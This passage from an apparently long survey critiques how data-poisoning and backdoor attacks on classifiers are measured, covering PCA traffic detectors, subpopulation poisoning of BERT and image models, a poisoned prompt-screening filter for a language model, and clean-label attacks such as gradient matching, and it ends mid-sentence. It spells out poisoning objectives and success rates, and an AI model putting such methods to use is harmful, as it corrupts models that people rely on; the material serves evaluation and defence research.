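The FPR is based on far less data than the FNR. A period counted as a negative only if all 144 flows stayed close to their own smoothed history, and for each flow the researchers ruled out the 1% of periods with the largest deviations. The test week had at most 2,016 negatives. If the flows deviated independently, only about 470 would remain (0.99¹⁴⁴ is 0.235), although flows that deviate at the same time would leave more. With so few negatives, the curve is coarse at the left edge, where an operator would want to work. The selection also removes odd but harmless traffic, the likely source of most false alarms, so the measured FPR is probably lower than an operator would see.

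The threshold also matters for the proposed defence. ANTIDOTE, the detector the paper is named after, looks for patterns with a large *median absolute deviation* instead of a large variance. A minority of extreme readings can't shift this measure of spread much. Nelson reports that 10% chaff changed the detector's ROC curve only slightly. But the old formula set the threshold far too low for the new residuals and would have flagged too much normal traffic, so the researchers replaced the formula as well. If they had changed only the patterns, counting errors at the default threshold would have made a more robust detector look useless.

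### One flow poisoned, but which floods missed?

Huang and colleagues call the attack targeted, and the attacker chooses one flow out of 144. The tests poisoned each flow in turn and averaged over the targets, so the success doesn't depend on a convenient choice of flow. Measuring how narrow the damage is would require poisoning one flow and then sending floods along the other 143. The FNRs above don't separate out missed floods on those other flows.

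The geometry suggests that poisoning one flow would also affect how well the detector monitors others. Suppose one of the four normal patterns comes to match the poisoned flow exactly. If the poisoned flow and a second flow each cross four links and share two, the cosine of the angle between their patterns is 2/4, and its square is 1/4. At least a quarter of the squared size of a flood on the second flow would therefore count as normal. A large flood would still raise an alarm, but one that was only just large enough before might not. Flows that share no link with the poisoned flow could become easier to monitor if the poisoned pattern displaced one that used to hide them.

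An average over targets can also hide large differences between them. An FNR of 28% might mean that the detector misses 28% of floods on every flow, or that it misses every flood on 40 flows and none on the rest. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a 28% chance of success could try again, but that works only if the chance is spread fairly evenly over time on the chosen flow. Nelson found that even on clean data, the detector is weaker on some flows than others. The two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently left small residuals, which makes floods on them easier to hide.

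### Poisoning slowly over several weeks

A sudden increase in chaff may itself raise alarms, and the detector then discards those readings before it retrains. The *boiling frog* attack avoids this by starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. Each retraining accepts most of the week's chaff as normal, so the next week's larger amount stands out less. The researchers set the chaff so that the average traffic on the target links grew by a fixed percentage each week:

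| Weekly growth | Links' traffic after three weeks, compared with the start | FNR after three weeks | Chaff that the detector rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 3.67% | none to reject |
| 1% or 2% | up 3% or 6% | high only after many weeks | about 5% |
| 5% | up 16% | 50% | about 5% |
| 15% | up 52% | over 70% | much more at first, then about 5% after a month |

The figures in the second column come from compounding the weekly increases. After three weeks at 5%, the links carry about 16% more traffic than at the start, close to the 18% with which the one-week attack reaches the same FNR. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper from the same project, describes the gradual attack as using much less chaff, which is true of each weekly step but not of the total. The attacker's main gain is that no single week shows a large jump.

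These rates come from artificial traffic. The Abilene data changed so much from week to week that PCA did not work consistently on it, so the researchers fitted a model to week 20 and generated many similar weeks. As they argue, this favours the defender, because PCA ought to succeed on stable traffic. But it leaves open how well a slow attack would work on a real network, where ordinary change might hide the chaff or undo its effect. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, that such detectors were difficult to tune on real traffic even without an attacker.

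### When the operator limits false alarms

An operator who watches the false positive rate (FPR) may interrupt an attack before it succeeds. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated, for a simpler detector, how far an attacker could get under this kind of monitoring. That detector averages its n most recent training points to find a centre, and flags any point more than a fixed radius r away from it.

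The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular target point outside this radius. The best method is to send points just inside the boundary, in the direction of the target. In the simplest version of the detector, each one moves the centre by r/n. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the *relative displacement* D, the distance the centre has moved towards the target divided by r. To hide an attack that lies 3r from the original centre, the attacker needs D = 2.

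An attacker who controls all the traffic needs only D × n points, or 2n in this example. If the detector instead keeps every point it has received, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the attacker needs about n(eᴰ − 1) points. That is 6.4n for D = 2 and 147n for D = 5. Keeping every point protects the detector, but it also stops it from adapting when legitimate traffic changes.

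Now suppose the attacker controls only a share ν of the traffic. On average, an attack point moves the centre forward by r/n, while a legitimate point pulls it back by D × r/n. The two balance when

ν = (1 − ν) × D, or D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. But this calculation assumes that the detector accepts all legitimate points. As the centre moves, some of them fall outside the radius and cause false alarms. The detector stops learning from these points, which weakens the pull back towards the original centre.

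The operator can address this weakness by intervening once the FPR exceeds a bound α. The attacker then has to stop before too many legitimate points fall outside the radius. How far the attacker can move the centre depends on the data. If all legitimate points lie within r/2 of the original centre, the attacker can move it by r/2 without causing any false alarms, and can then hide points up to 1.5r from the original centre in the direction of the shift. Kloft and Laskov conclude that suitable limits put a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain, and report that experiments with real web traffic and exploits confirmed their bounds.

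Their measure, D, is a distance rather than an error rate. The detector catches the one chosen attack until D reaches the required value, then misses it. Converting D into an FNR would require knowing how far all the other attacks lie from the centre.

The same limit on the FPR would have done little against the PCA attack, in which the FPR fell. Kloft and Laskov's detector has a region of fixed size, so moving it towards an attack leaves out legitimate traffic on the other side. Poisoned PCA changes the shape of its region and computes a new threshold, so the region can include the attack and still cover the legitimate traffic. A limit on the FPR constrains an attacker only if the attack has to cause false alarms before it succeeds.

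### A later test on neural detectors

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried gradual poisoning on detectors for industrial control systems. These detectors use *autoencoders*, neural networks that compress sensor readings and then reconstruct them, and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error is large. As with PCA, the operator regularly retrains the detector on only the data that raised no alarm. The attacker controls a sensor and wants to report, say, a low water level while the tank overflows.

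This attacker knew every parameter of the detector and could compute the poison by optimisation, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues' realistic attackers used simple rules. But the poisoning worked only for a small set of attack types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water treatment testbed, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks.

Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that neural detectors of physical processes are more robust to poisoning than malware or image classifiers. Ten failed attacks on one dataset are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Even if the ten were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Another algorithm might also find poison that the two they used missed.

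Under the paper's definition, poisoning succeeds only if the detector then raises no alarm on the chosen attack and none on clean validation data. The second condition requires an FPR of zero on that data, so poisoning that causes false alarms there does not count as a success. The definition does not test whether other attacks also go undetected, and a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

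## Poisoning one group of inputs and checking the damage to the rest

The focused attack on SpamBayes and the attack on one Abilene flow both had narrow targets, but neither evaluation included a separate error rate for untargeted inputs. A direct test of whether an attack is narrow has to measure errors on both targeted and untargeted inputs.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines this test for attacks on a *subpopulation*, a group of inputs that resemble one another. The test compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on the same data plus the poison. The *target damage* is how much higher the poisoned model's error rate is than the clean model's on test inputs inside the group. The *collateral damage* is the same difference on all other test inputs. The group can be as small as one input or as large as the whole test set, so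 the test works for targeted attacks, indiscriminate attacks and those in between.

### Two rises in error

Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs, of which 200 (2%) belong to the target group. A clean model gets 5% wrong both inside and outside the group. After poisoning, the error rate is 65% inside and 5.5% outside, so the target damage is 60 percentage points and the collateral damage 0.5 points. The overall error rate is

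0.02 × 65% + 0.98 × 5.5% = 6.7%.

Overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 93.3%, so an operator might blame an unlucky training run, even though the classifier now misclassifies most of the targeted group.

The attack causes 120 extra errors inside the group and 49 outside it, so nearly three in ten of the new errors fall on inputs the attacker didn't care about. Comparing only error rates makes the attack look extremely narrow, because the rate rises 120 times as much inside the group as outside it.

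The collateral damage is harder to measure, because it is small and training is partly random. Suppose the error rate outside the group has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between training runs with different random seeds. The difference between one clean and one poisoned model then has a standard error of 0.42 points, and a rise of 0.5 points could easily arise by chance. Averaging over five models of each kind reduces the standard error to 0.19 points, and a rise of 0.5 points is then unlikely to arise by chance.

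The clean error rate on the group matters just as much. In a small preprint, *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a network to recognise six kinds of vehicle by sound, then relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars. The poisoned models labelled 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three seeds, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck would lower accuracy by at most 2.7 points if nothing else changed.

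If the clean model had recognised nearly all trucks, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.5 points, but it did not fall. Either the clean model already mislabelled many trucks, or accuracy on other classes happened to improve. A model that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%, so the first explanation is plausible. Dahme reports that the clean model labelled almost no trucks as cars, but not how many it mislabelled in other ways, so the target damage remains unknown.

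### Groups from annotations and from clusters

Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can add training examples but cannot see or change the existing ones. The attacker has a separate sample of similar data and uses it to choose which group of inputs to target.

One method, *FeatureMatch*, uses annotations to define groups, such as all the people in a photo collection who share a race and an age band. The other method, *ClusterMatch*, needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on the separate sample and sorts the inputs into 100 clusters by how close the network's internal values for them are. With either method, the attacker then takes examples from the chosen group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. The budget, α, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the group.

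The researchers used four datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), UTKFace (faces, from which the model predicts gender), IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) and UCI Adult (census records, from which the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000). They retrained part or all of two existing networks, VGG-16 for images and BERT for text. The table gives averages for the five clusters with the most target damage at α = 1.

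| Dataset | Model | Target damage (points) | Collateral damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small network | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, all layers retrained | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, last layer retrained | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, all layers retrained | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB | BERT, last layers retrained | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB | BERT, all layers retrained | 12.9 | 0.5 |
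| UCI Adult | small network | 34.3 | 1.4 |

Target damage is much larger than collateral damage in every row, but an attack can still cause more errors outside the target group than inside it. An average cluster contains about 100 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the retrained VGG-16, target damage of 61.6 points on 100 images is about 62 extra errors, while collateral damage of 1.3 points on the other 9,900 is about 129. If the collateral figure is accurate, this attack caused about twice as many errors outside the group as inside it.

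Some of the 1.3 points may come from random variation in training, however, since Jagielski and colleagues do not mention repeating these experiments with different seeds. In one IMDB row, the error rate outside the group fell slightly after poisoning, which suggests that changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.

The damage also depends on how the attacker forms the groups. On CIFAR-10, clusters based on raw pixels gave the small network 18.7 points of target damage instead of 32.7. When the attacker built the clusters with a different kind of network from the victim's, the damage to the retrained VGG-16 was about 16 points instead of 62. This damage hardly changed between α = 0.5 and α = 2, which is odd because four times as much poison should normally do more harm.

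Annotated groups were usually harder to damage than clusters. On UTKFace with only the last layer retrained, damage to the five worst-hit annotated groups averaged 19.2 points at α = 2, compared with 33.5 for clusters. The lower figure better reflects the threat to particular people, because an attacker targeting them can't choose whichever cluster is easiest to damage. But the damage can still be serious. On UCI Adult, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

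In all these tests, the researchers counted errors only on group members that the attacker had not used. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) follows the same rule with bird photographs. The attacker has 20 photographs of one species, and only the remaining photographs of that species count towards success. Without this rule, a model that had only memorised the attacker's examples would seem to fail on the whole group.

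### Small groups and the choice of the worst

Reporting only the worst five of 100 clusters exaggerates the damage, because some clusters look bad by chance. Suppose each cluster has 40 test inputs, and one input in ten is classified correctly in one training run but not in another. Even without an attack, a cluster's error rate would then change between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the five largest rises among the 100 clusters would average about 10 points.

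The 61.6 points on CIFAR-10 are far too large to explain this way. The 13.2 points on UTKFace are less convincing, and the 2.9 on IMDB could easily be noise. Researchers can avoid the problem by picking the worst groups with one set of models and measuring the damage with newly trained ones.

Rates for very small groups also change in large steps. The annotated UTKFace group that was easiest to attack was Latino and Middle Eastern people aged 60 or over, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. The largest target damage for annotated groups on this dataset was exactly 40 points at all three budgets. This would fit a group with only five test images, two of which the model misclassified each time. Any such percentage should be reported with the number of images.

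### One ratio for the whole test set

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe their attack StingRay, which poisons a classifier so that it mislabels one chosen input. They measured the side effects on other inputs with the *performance drop ratio* (PDR). This is the poisoned classifier's performance divided by the clean classifier's, so a PDR of 1 means no loss.

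Performance here means accuracy when the classes are about equal in size, and the F1 score when positives are rare. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and *precision* (the share of flagged inputs that really are positives).

| Classifier | Poisoned examples per attack | Attacks that succeeded | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Android malware | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
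| Software flaws that hackers will exploit | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Organisations that will suffer a data breach | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

These ratios are hard to interpret without the clean performance. The clean image classifier was 78% accurate, so a PDR of 0.97 means an accuracy of about 75.7%. An attack on one image therefore caused about 230 extra errors per 10,000 images. For a classifier that was 99% accurate, the same PDR would mean the error rate roughly quadrupled, from 1% to 4%.

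Suciu and colleagues chose a ratio because the performance of a classifier that makes few errors can drop less before anyone gets suspicious. But a fixed ratio allows such a classifier a larger drop. At 0.97, performance can fall 3 points from 99% but only 2.3 points from 78%.

When performance is measured by F1, the ratio also hides which error rate changed. The malware test set had about 2,200 malicious apps and 47,000 harmless ones, and the clean F1 score was 94%. If precision and recall were both 94%, a PDR of 0.99 could come from about 45 more false alarms, which would raise the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, or from about 40 more missed malicious apps, which would raise the false negative rate by 1.8 percentage points.

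Training randomness also affected the success rates. Even an attacker who knew everything about the image classifier succeeded on 78% of targets in a private copy of the model but only 70% in the victim's model. The researchers traced the gap to the software, which processed training examples in a different order each time.

Defences can cause collateral damage too, sometimes more than the attack. A defence called Micromodels, which discards training examples that look suspicious, left the exploit predictor with a PDR of 0.33 and corrected none of the attacks. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' tests on UTKFace, a defence called activation clustering found all the poison but also removed a quarter of the training data. Damage to the target group fell only from 22 to 19 points, and the error rate outside the group rose by 3.8 points, compared with an average of 0.3 from the attacks.

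### Where the group ends

Suciu and colleagues found that the drop on CIFAR-10 came from the poisoned model giving the attacker's label to test images similar to the target. Whether this counts as collateral damage depends on how broadly one defines the targeted group.

In the example with 10,000 inputs, suppose that 200 of the inputs outside the group closely resemble its members, and that 40 of the 49 extra errors fall on them. The error rate of these neighbours then rises by 20 points, while that of the remaining 9,600 inputs rises by only 0.09 points. If the researchers included the neighbours in the group, the same attack on the same models would show target damage of 40 points instead of 60, and collateral damage of 0.09 points instead of 0.5.

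Changing the number of clusters also moves their edges. Jagielski and colleagues tried between 50 and 400 clusters and found little difference in the damage, but with 400, some clusters had no members in the test set. It is safer to report separate rates for the group, its near neighbours and everything else. Researchers should decide what counts as a neighbour before they look at the errors.

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a classifier that screens prompts to a language model, so that it would flag harmless exam questions on a chosen subject. The false positive rate averaged 77.8% on the five subjects they targeted and 4.7% on other subjects, compared with almost zero without poisoning. The attack on econometrics also raised false positives on other subjects, probably because econometrics overlaps with fields such as machine learning.

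As with the missed floods on Abilene, the average can hide large differences. A filter with a false positive rate of 4.7% might block about one harmless question in twenty on every subject, or a large share in a few related fields and almost none elsewhere.

### Several measures with one name

*CohortHijack* (2026), which tests software that identifies types of cells, measures "collateral damage" as the share of non-target cells whose predicted label changes. This includes changes from a wrong label to the right one, so more collateral damage does not always mean a higher error rate.

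The earlier example shows how far these measures can differ. Suppose it has two classes, 10% of the 9,800 inputs outside the group are positives, and the clean model misclassifies 5% of each class.

| Source | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | rise in the error rate outside the group | 0.5 points |
| *CohortHijack* | share of labels outside the group that changed | between 0.5% and 10.5% |
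| Suciu and colleagues | poisoned accuracy divided by clean accuracy, over all inputs | 0.98 |

The share of changed labels has such a wide range because corrected errors can offset new ones. At one extreme, the poisoned model makes 49 new errors and corrects none. At the other, it corrects all 490 old errors and makes 539 new ones.

When Suciu and colleagues use F1 instead of accuracy, their ratio depends partly on precision, which is a poor measure of missed positives. If all 49 extra errors are false negatives, the false negative rate outside the group doubles from 5% to 10%, but precision falls by only 1.2 points. Precision also depends on the base rate. Reporting the false positive and false negative rates separately, inside and outside the group, avoids both problems.

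### When a trigger defines the group

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe the target set of a backdoor attack as every input that carries the attacker's trigger, the pattern planted in the training data. The attacker therefore doesn't need to find a group of similar inputs. Researchers add the trigger to test inputs and count how often the attack succeeds on them, and they measure the damage to the rest using inputs without the trigger.

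When researchers measure how often a backdoor attack succeeds, they have to leave out inputs that already belong to the class the attacker wants. Suppose a trigger is meant to make a detector label inputs harmless, but the trigger has no effect. The detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%, and 90% of the test inputs are harmless. If the researchers add the trigger to every input, the detector will still label about 90% of them harmless, so the attack will appear to succeed about 90% of the time. With ten classes of equal size, a useless backdoor would still appear to succeed about 10% of the time.

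*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this mistake. It tests models that classify rows of a table by comparing them with labelled example rows, some of which the attacker has poisoned. It measures the attack's success rate as the share of triggered malicious rows that the model labels benign, and separately measures accuracy on rows without the trigger.

Even on malicious inputs alone, the useless backdoor above would score 10%, because the detector already missed that many. Two controls help isolate the backdoor's effect. One is to run the inputs with the trigger through a clean model, since the trigger may cause errors by itself. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, one trigger sets several features to ten standard deviations above their average, which could cause errors even in a clean model.

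The other control is to run the same inputs through the poisoned model without the trigger. Dahme did this in a second experiment on the vehicle sounds, which added a small white square to the image of each poisoned recording. The poisoned model labelled 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the square, so the trigger had added nothing and the poison had damaged all trucks as a group. The result with the square would normally suggest an excellent backdoor if reported alone.

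A backdoored model may also respond to part of the trigger, or to a harmless pattern that looks like it, and a test set with few such inputs won't reveal this. To find out how narrow the backdoor is, researchers have to add altered versions of the trigger to test inputs and count those errors separately.

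## Poisoning the prediction for one chosen image

A backdoor works only on inputs to which the attacker can add the trigger. Other poisoning attacks leave the input unchanged and target one test image that the attacker picks in advance. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. To get one particular bag classified as safe, the attacker slightly alters a few of the training images. The alterations are too small to change what the images show, so a person checking them still labels them correctly. These are called *clean-label* attacks.

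The attacker chooses a single image and the wrong label they want the classifier to give it. One error barely changes the overall error rate, so researchers repeat the attack on many target images and report how often it succeeds. The success rate depends heavily on which targets they use.

### What the poison images optimise

Three attacks of this kind appear throughout the literature. In each, the attacker alters training images from the class they want the model to assign to the target. For example, they alter pictures of frogs to get an airplane labelled "frog".

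*Feature collision* comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The early layers of a neural network turn an image x into a list of numbers, its features f(x), and the last layer separates the classes by their features. Given the target t and an ordinary frog picture b, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

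‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term gives x nearly the same features as the airplane, and the second keeps x looking like the frog. When the network learns to label x "frog", the boundary between the classes moves, and the airplane often ends up on the frog side too.

*Bullseye polytope* uses several poison images and arranges their features around the target's, so that their average matches the target's. If the last layer labels all the poisons "frog", it must give the same label to every point between them, including the target. The attack refines *convex polytope*, an attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) that lets the target's features lie anywhere among those of the poisons.

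*Gradient matching*, the attack in *Witches' Brew*, works on the training process itself. Each training step changes the network's parameters in a direction given by the gradient of the loss. Let g_t be the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target, and g_p the summed gradient of the poison images with their correct labels. The attacker alters the poison images to minimise

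1 − ⟨g_t, g_p⟩ / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. Each step that fits the poison images then also pushes the network towards the wrong answer for the target.

The first two attacks need the features to stay roughly fixed, as they do in *transfer learning*, where the victim takes a network that someone else has trained and retrains only its last layer. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all layers, the network adjusted its early layers until the poison image had the features of a frog again and no longer those of the airplane. Geiping and colleagues compared the three objectives on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs, bullseye polytope in 3.75% and feature collision in 1.25%.

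### Putting the attacks on one benchmark

Early success rates came from very different tests. Shafahi and colleagues reported that feature collision, using one poison image per attack, succeeded on all 1,099 targets in a dog-versus-fish task and lowered overall accuracy by an average of only 0.2 points. They warned that this result would not hold in general, because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801) and could therefore fit every image perfectly, including the poison.

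Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced the original tests of four attacks, then changed one component at a time. In their original settings, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%. With a more common training algorithm and routine random cropping and flipping of the training images, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. Several attacks also succeeded much less often on ResNet-18 than on the older or narrower networks used in the original papers.

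The original papers also differed in how much an attacker could change an image. Feature collision had no fixed limit, and some of its poisoned images of cats were no longer recognisable as cats. Convex polytope could change each pixel value by up to 25.5 on a scale of 255. Each paper had mostly tested one pair of classes, such as airplanes to be labelled as frogs, in 30 to 50 trials. Even poisoning a fixed 1% of the training data did not make results comparable, because success also changed with the size of the dataset, and whether feature collision or convex polytope did better depended on that size.

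Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark fixed these choices. Every attack used the same randomly drawn targets and could change pixel values by at most 8. For transfer learning, the data used to train the early layers did not overlap with the data that contained the poison. The researchers tested the poison on the one network the attacker knew and on networks the attacker had not seen. Most rates came from 100 trials. TinyImageNet, the second dataset, has 200 classes of small photographs.

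| Attack | CIFAR-10: transfer, known network | transfer, unseen networks | from scratch | TinyImageNet: transfer, known network | transfer, unseen networks | from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

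Bullseye polytope was clearly the best of the three attacks tested on transfer learning when the attacker knew the network. When the victim trained from scratch, gradient matching did best on CIFAR-10 and bullseye polytope did best on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet lead is weak evidence because those tests had only 25 trials, so 44% to 32% means 11 successes to 8. The two weakest attacks in the first column switch order on TinyImageNet, where the gap of 49% to 14% is too large to be due to chance.

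A common benchmark makes attacks comparable with each other, but the success rates still depend on the benchmark's test conditions. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the same benchmark and got a success rate of 45% on ResNet-18, half of the 90% in their own tests with the same network, dataset and 1% budget. Their own tests allowed pixel changes of up to 16 instead of 8 and used ten targets instead of 100.

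Another difficulty in the luggage example is that a scanner is unlikely to produce exactly the image the attacker planned for. When Schwarzschild and colleagues merely mirrored the target image, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time.

### 900 attacks on 100 airplanes

Each benchmark trial attacks a different target, usually only once. So, as with the missed floods on Abilene, the average across trials cannot show whether the attack is equally likely to succeed on every target or works on only some of them.

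Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, separated these possibilities by repeating each attack. They took the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set and used gradient matching to try to make the network give each image each of the nine wrong labels, 900 attacks in all. They ran each attack eight times, poisoning 1% of the training data and starting the network from a new random point each time. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight runs and 17.44% succeeded in at most three.

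Chance alone is unlikely to produce this spread. If every attack had the same 78.94% probability of success in every run, the probability of eight successes would be 0.7894⁸, or about 15%, and that of three or fewer would be about 1.3%.

| Successes in eight runs | Attacks observed | Attacks expected at a uniform 78.94% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 528 | 136 |
| 4 to 7 | 215 | 752 |
| 0 to 3 | 157 | 12 |

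Most attacks were therefore either nearly certain to work or unlikely to work, and fewer than a quarter fell in between. The 900 attacks share 100 images of one class, so the exact percentages may differ for other images, but the departure from a uniform success rate is far too large to be explained by this limited set of images.

Because of this spread, an average over a few targets is less precise than the number of runs suggests. The figures above imply that success rates vary between attacks with a standard deviation of roughly 30 points. An average over ten random targets would then have a standard error of about 10 points, however often the researchers repeated each attack. Treating ten targets with eight runs each as 80 independent trials would give only about 4.6 points. Earlier results from Geiping and colleagues, who used ten targets and eight runs, show a similar gap. On a small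 network, feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time with a reported standard error of 12.85 points, compared with 5.6 for 80 independent trials.

How often the attack succeeds depends on the wrong label as well as the image. In a larger experiment on all ten classes, Xu and colleagues found that attacks on airplane images succeeded 57% of the time with the hardest wrong label and 74% with the easiest. For birds, the rates were 60% and 84%.

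### Predicting which images are easy to poison

*Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same work, proposed three measures of how hard a target is to poison. A defender can compute all three from clean models, without running an attack.

*Ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA) records how consistently clean networks classify the image correctly while they train. If M networks each train for N passes through the data, and f_{m,n}(x) is the label that network m gives image x after pass n, then

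EPA = (1/MN) × the number of pairs (m, n) for which f_{m,n}(x) is the true label.

On CIFAR-10 the researchers used 100 networks and 40 passes, so each EPA summarises 4,000 predictions. A car with an EPA of 0.9988 took on the attacker's label in 22% of 72 attack runs, compared with 90% for a car with an EPA of 0.68 and 99% for one with an EPA of 0.03. The final network's confidence in the true label was a much worse guide to whether an attack would succeed. Among airplanes that the attacker wanted labelled as birds, the attack succeeded on 47% of a group with an average confidence of 99.85%, and on 91% of a group with a higher average confidence, 99.99%, but a lower EPA.

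The main comparison in the 2026 version used the 50 airplanes with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. The researchers ran gradient matching on each image eight times for each of the nine wrong labels, against ResNet-18 trained from scratch with a 1% budget. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA airplanes and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. EPA came from separate clean networks, so choosing the extremes did not inflate the gap through luck, as picking the worst-hit clusters can. But the gap was widest for classes like airplanes and small for cats and dogs, which the clean network classified less accurately.

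A low EPA also means that the clean classifier often gets the image wrong without any attack. Across all ten classes, in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, at least one of the 100 clean networks already gave the attacker's label at the end of training. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations when they compared wrong labels, but do not describe doing so when they compared images by EPA. Including them probably has little effect on the 93.83% success rate for low-EPA airplanes. Even if all 1,135 had low EPA and would have succeeded without poison, they would make up about a quarter of the low-EPA combinations, and removing the same share from the airplanes would still leave a success rate of about 92%.

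The clean baseline matters more to someone who only wants to count the new errors an attack causes. Clean networks almost never recognised the car with an EPA of 0.03, so poisoning mostly changed which wrong label it received. A detector with two classes would already misclassify an image like that, so poisoning could not add an error.

EPA is much better at picking out extremes than at ranking ordinary images. On 200 randomly chosen airplane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, which accounts for 26%. One reason may be that EPA mainly identifies the minority of images that are hard to attack. In a small test on another network, VGG-13, gradient matching succeeded in 9% of runs against images with a high EPA for one wrong label, 97% against those with a middling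 EPA and 100% against those with a low EPA.

Poisoning more of the training data did not remove the difference between hard and easy images. On ten hard CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with 1% of the training data poisoned to 73% with 5%. On ten easy images, it was 70% with only 0.1% poisoned. The attacker needed 2,500 poison images on the hard targets to do about as well as with 50 on the easy ones.

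Computing EPA requires the true label, so the 2026 version adds a substitute, the *dominant prediction score*. This is the share of predictions that go to the most common label, whether or not that label is correct. An image that clean networks consistently misclassify gets a high score, although the same image is rated easy to poison under EPA.

### Predicting which wrong label will work

EPA is the same for all nine wrong labels. The other two measures depend on the label the attacker wants. Let w_c be the parameters of a clean network and g the gradient of its loss when the target image carries the wrong label. The *poisoning distance* δ is the smallest single step along this gradient that produces the attacker's label:

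δ = min{η > 0 : f(x; w_c − ηg) = the attacker's label}.

A larger δ should mean a harder attack. Despite its name, δ is a multiplier. The parameters move a distance of δ‖g‖, so two images with the same δ can need changes of very different size. Computing δ has the advantage of requiring only the network's weights, not the training data.

The *budget lower bound* τ starts from the altered parameters, w_p = w_c − δg. If training arrived at w_p, the clean images would pull the parameters away again, and the poison would have to cancel this pull. Three of the same researchers had published a theorem in 2023 on how much poison this takes. Its simplified form says that the poisoned share of the training data must be at least

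τ = max{⟨w_p, g_c⟩ / K, 0},

where g_c is the average gradient on the clean training images at w_p, and K is a constant that depends only on the number of classes.

For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that had the lowest success rate with the one that had the highest. Both δ and τ should be larger for the harder label, the one with the lower success rate. Each was larger in eight of the ten classes. δ failed on cats and horses, and τ failed on dogs and horses. A measure with no predictive value would do at least this well about 5% of the time. Among images with similar EPAs, sorting by δ or τ also separated success rates more widely than sorting by EPA.

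τ is a lower bound on the poison needed to reach one particular set of parameters, and an attacker could reach a different set that mislabels the same image with less poison. The class averages of τ were also only 0.04% to 0.34% of the training data, well below the attacker's budget of 1%. At that budget, τ usually does not rule out an attack and is useful only for ranking.

Whether EPA works beyond CIFAR-10 is uncertain. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported that it predicted difficulty on TinyImageNet, where, for one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded in 19% of runs against high-EPA images and 81% against low-EPA ones. In the 2026 version, those rates are 66% and 25%, the opposite of what EPA predicts. Xu and colleagues now attribute the failure to underfitting, since TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class. But the 2025 test used only four images at each extreme, and the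 2026 rates are consistent with four images and eight runs per image, so both results are weak evidence.

### Who chooses the target

Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should report success on the hardest targets, because security guarantees concern the worst case and an average over random images overstates what attacks can do. But the worst case for a defender is the target on which the attack works best, since an attacker who can choose the target will pick an easy one.

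Let p(x) be the success rate on target x, and w(x) the probability that the attacker needs x in particular. The success rate to expect is

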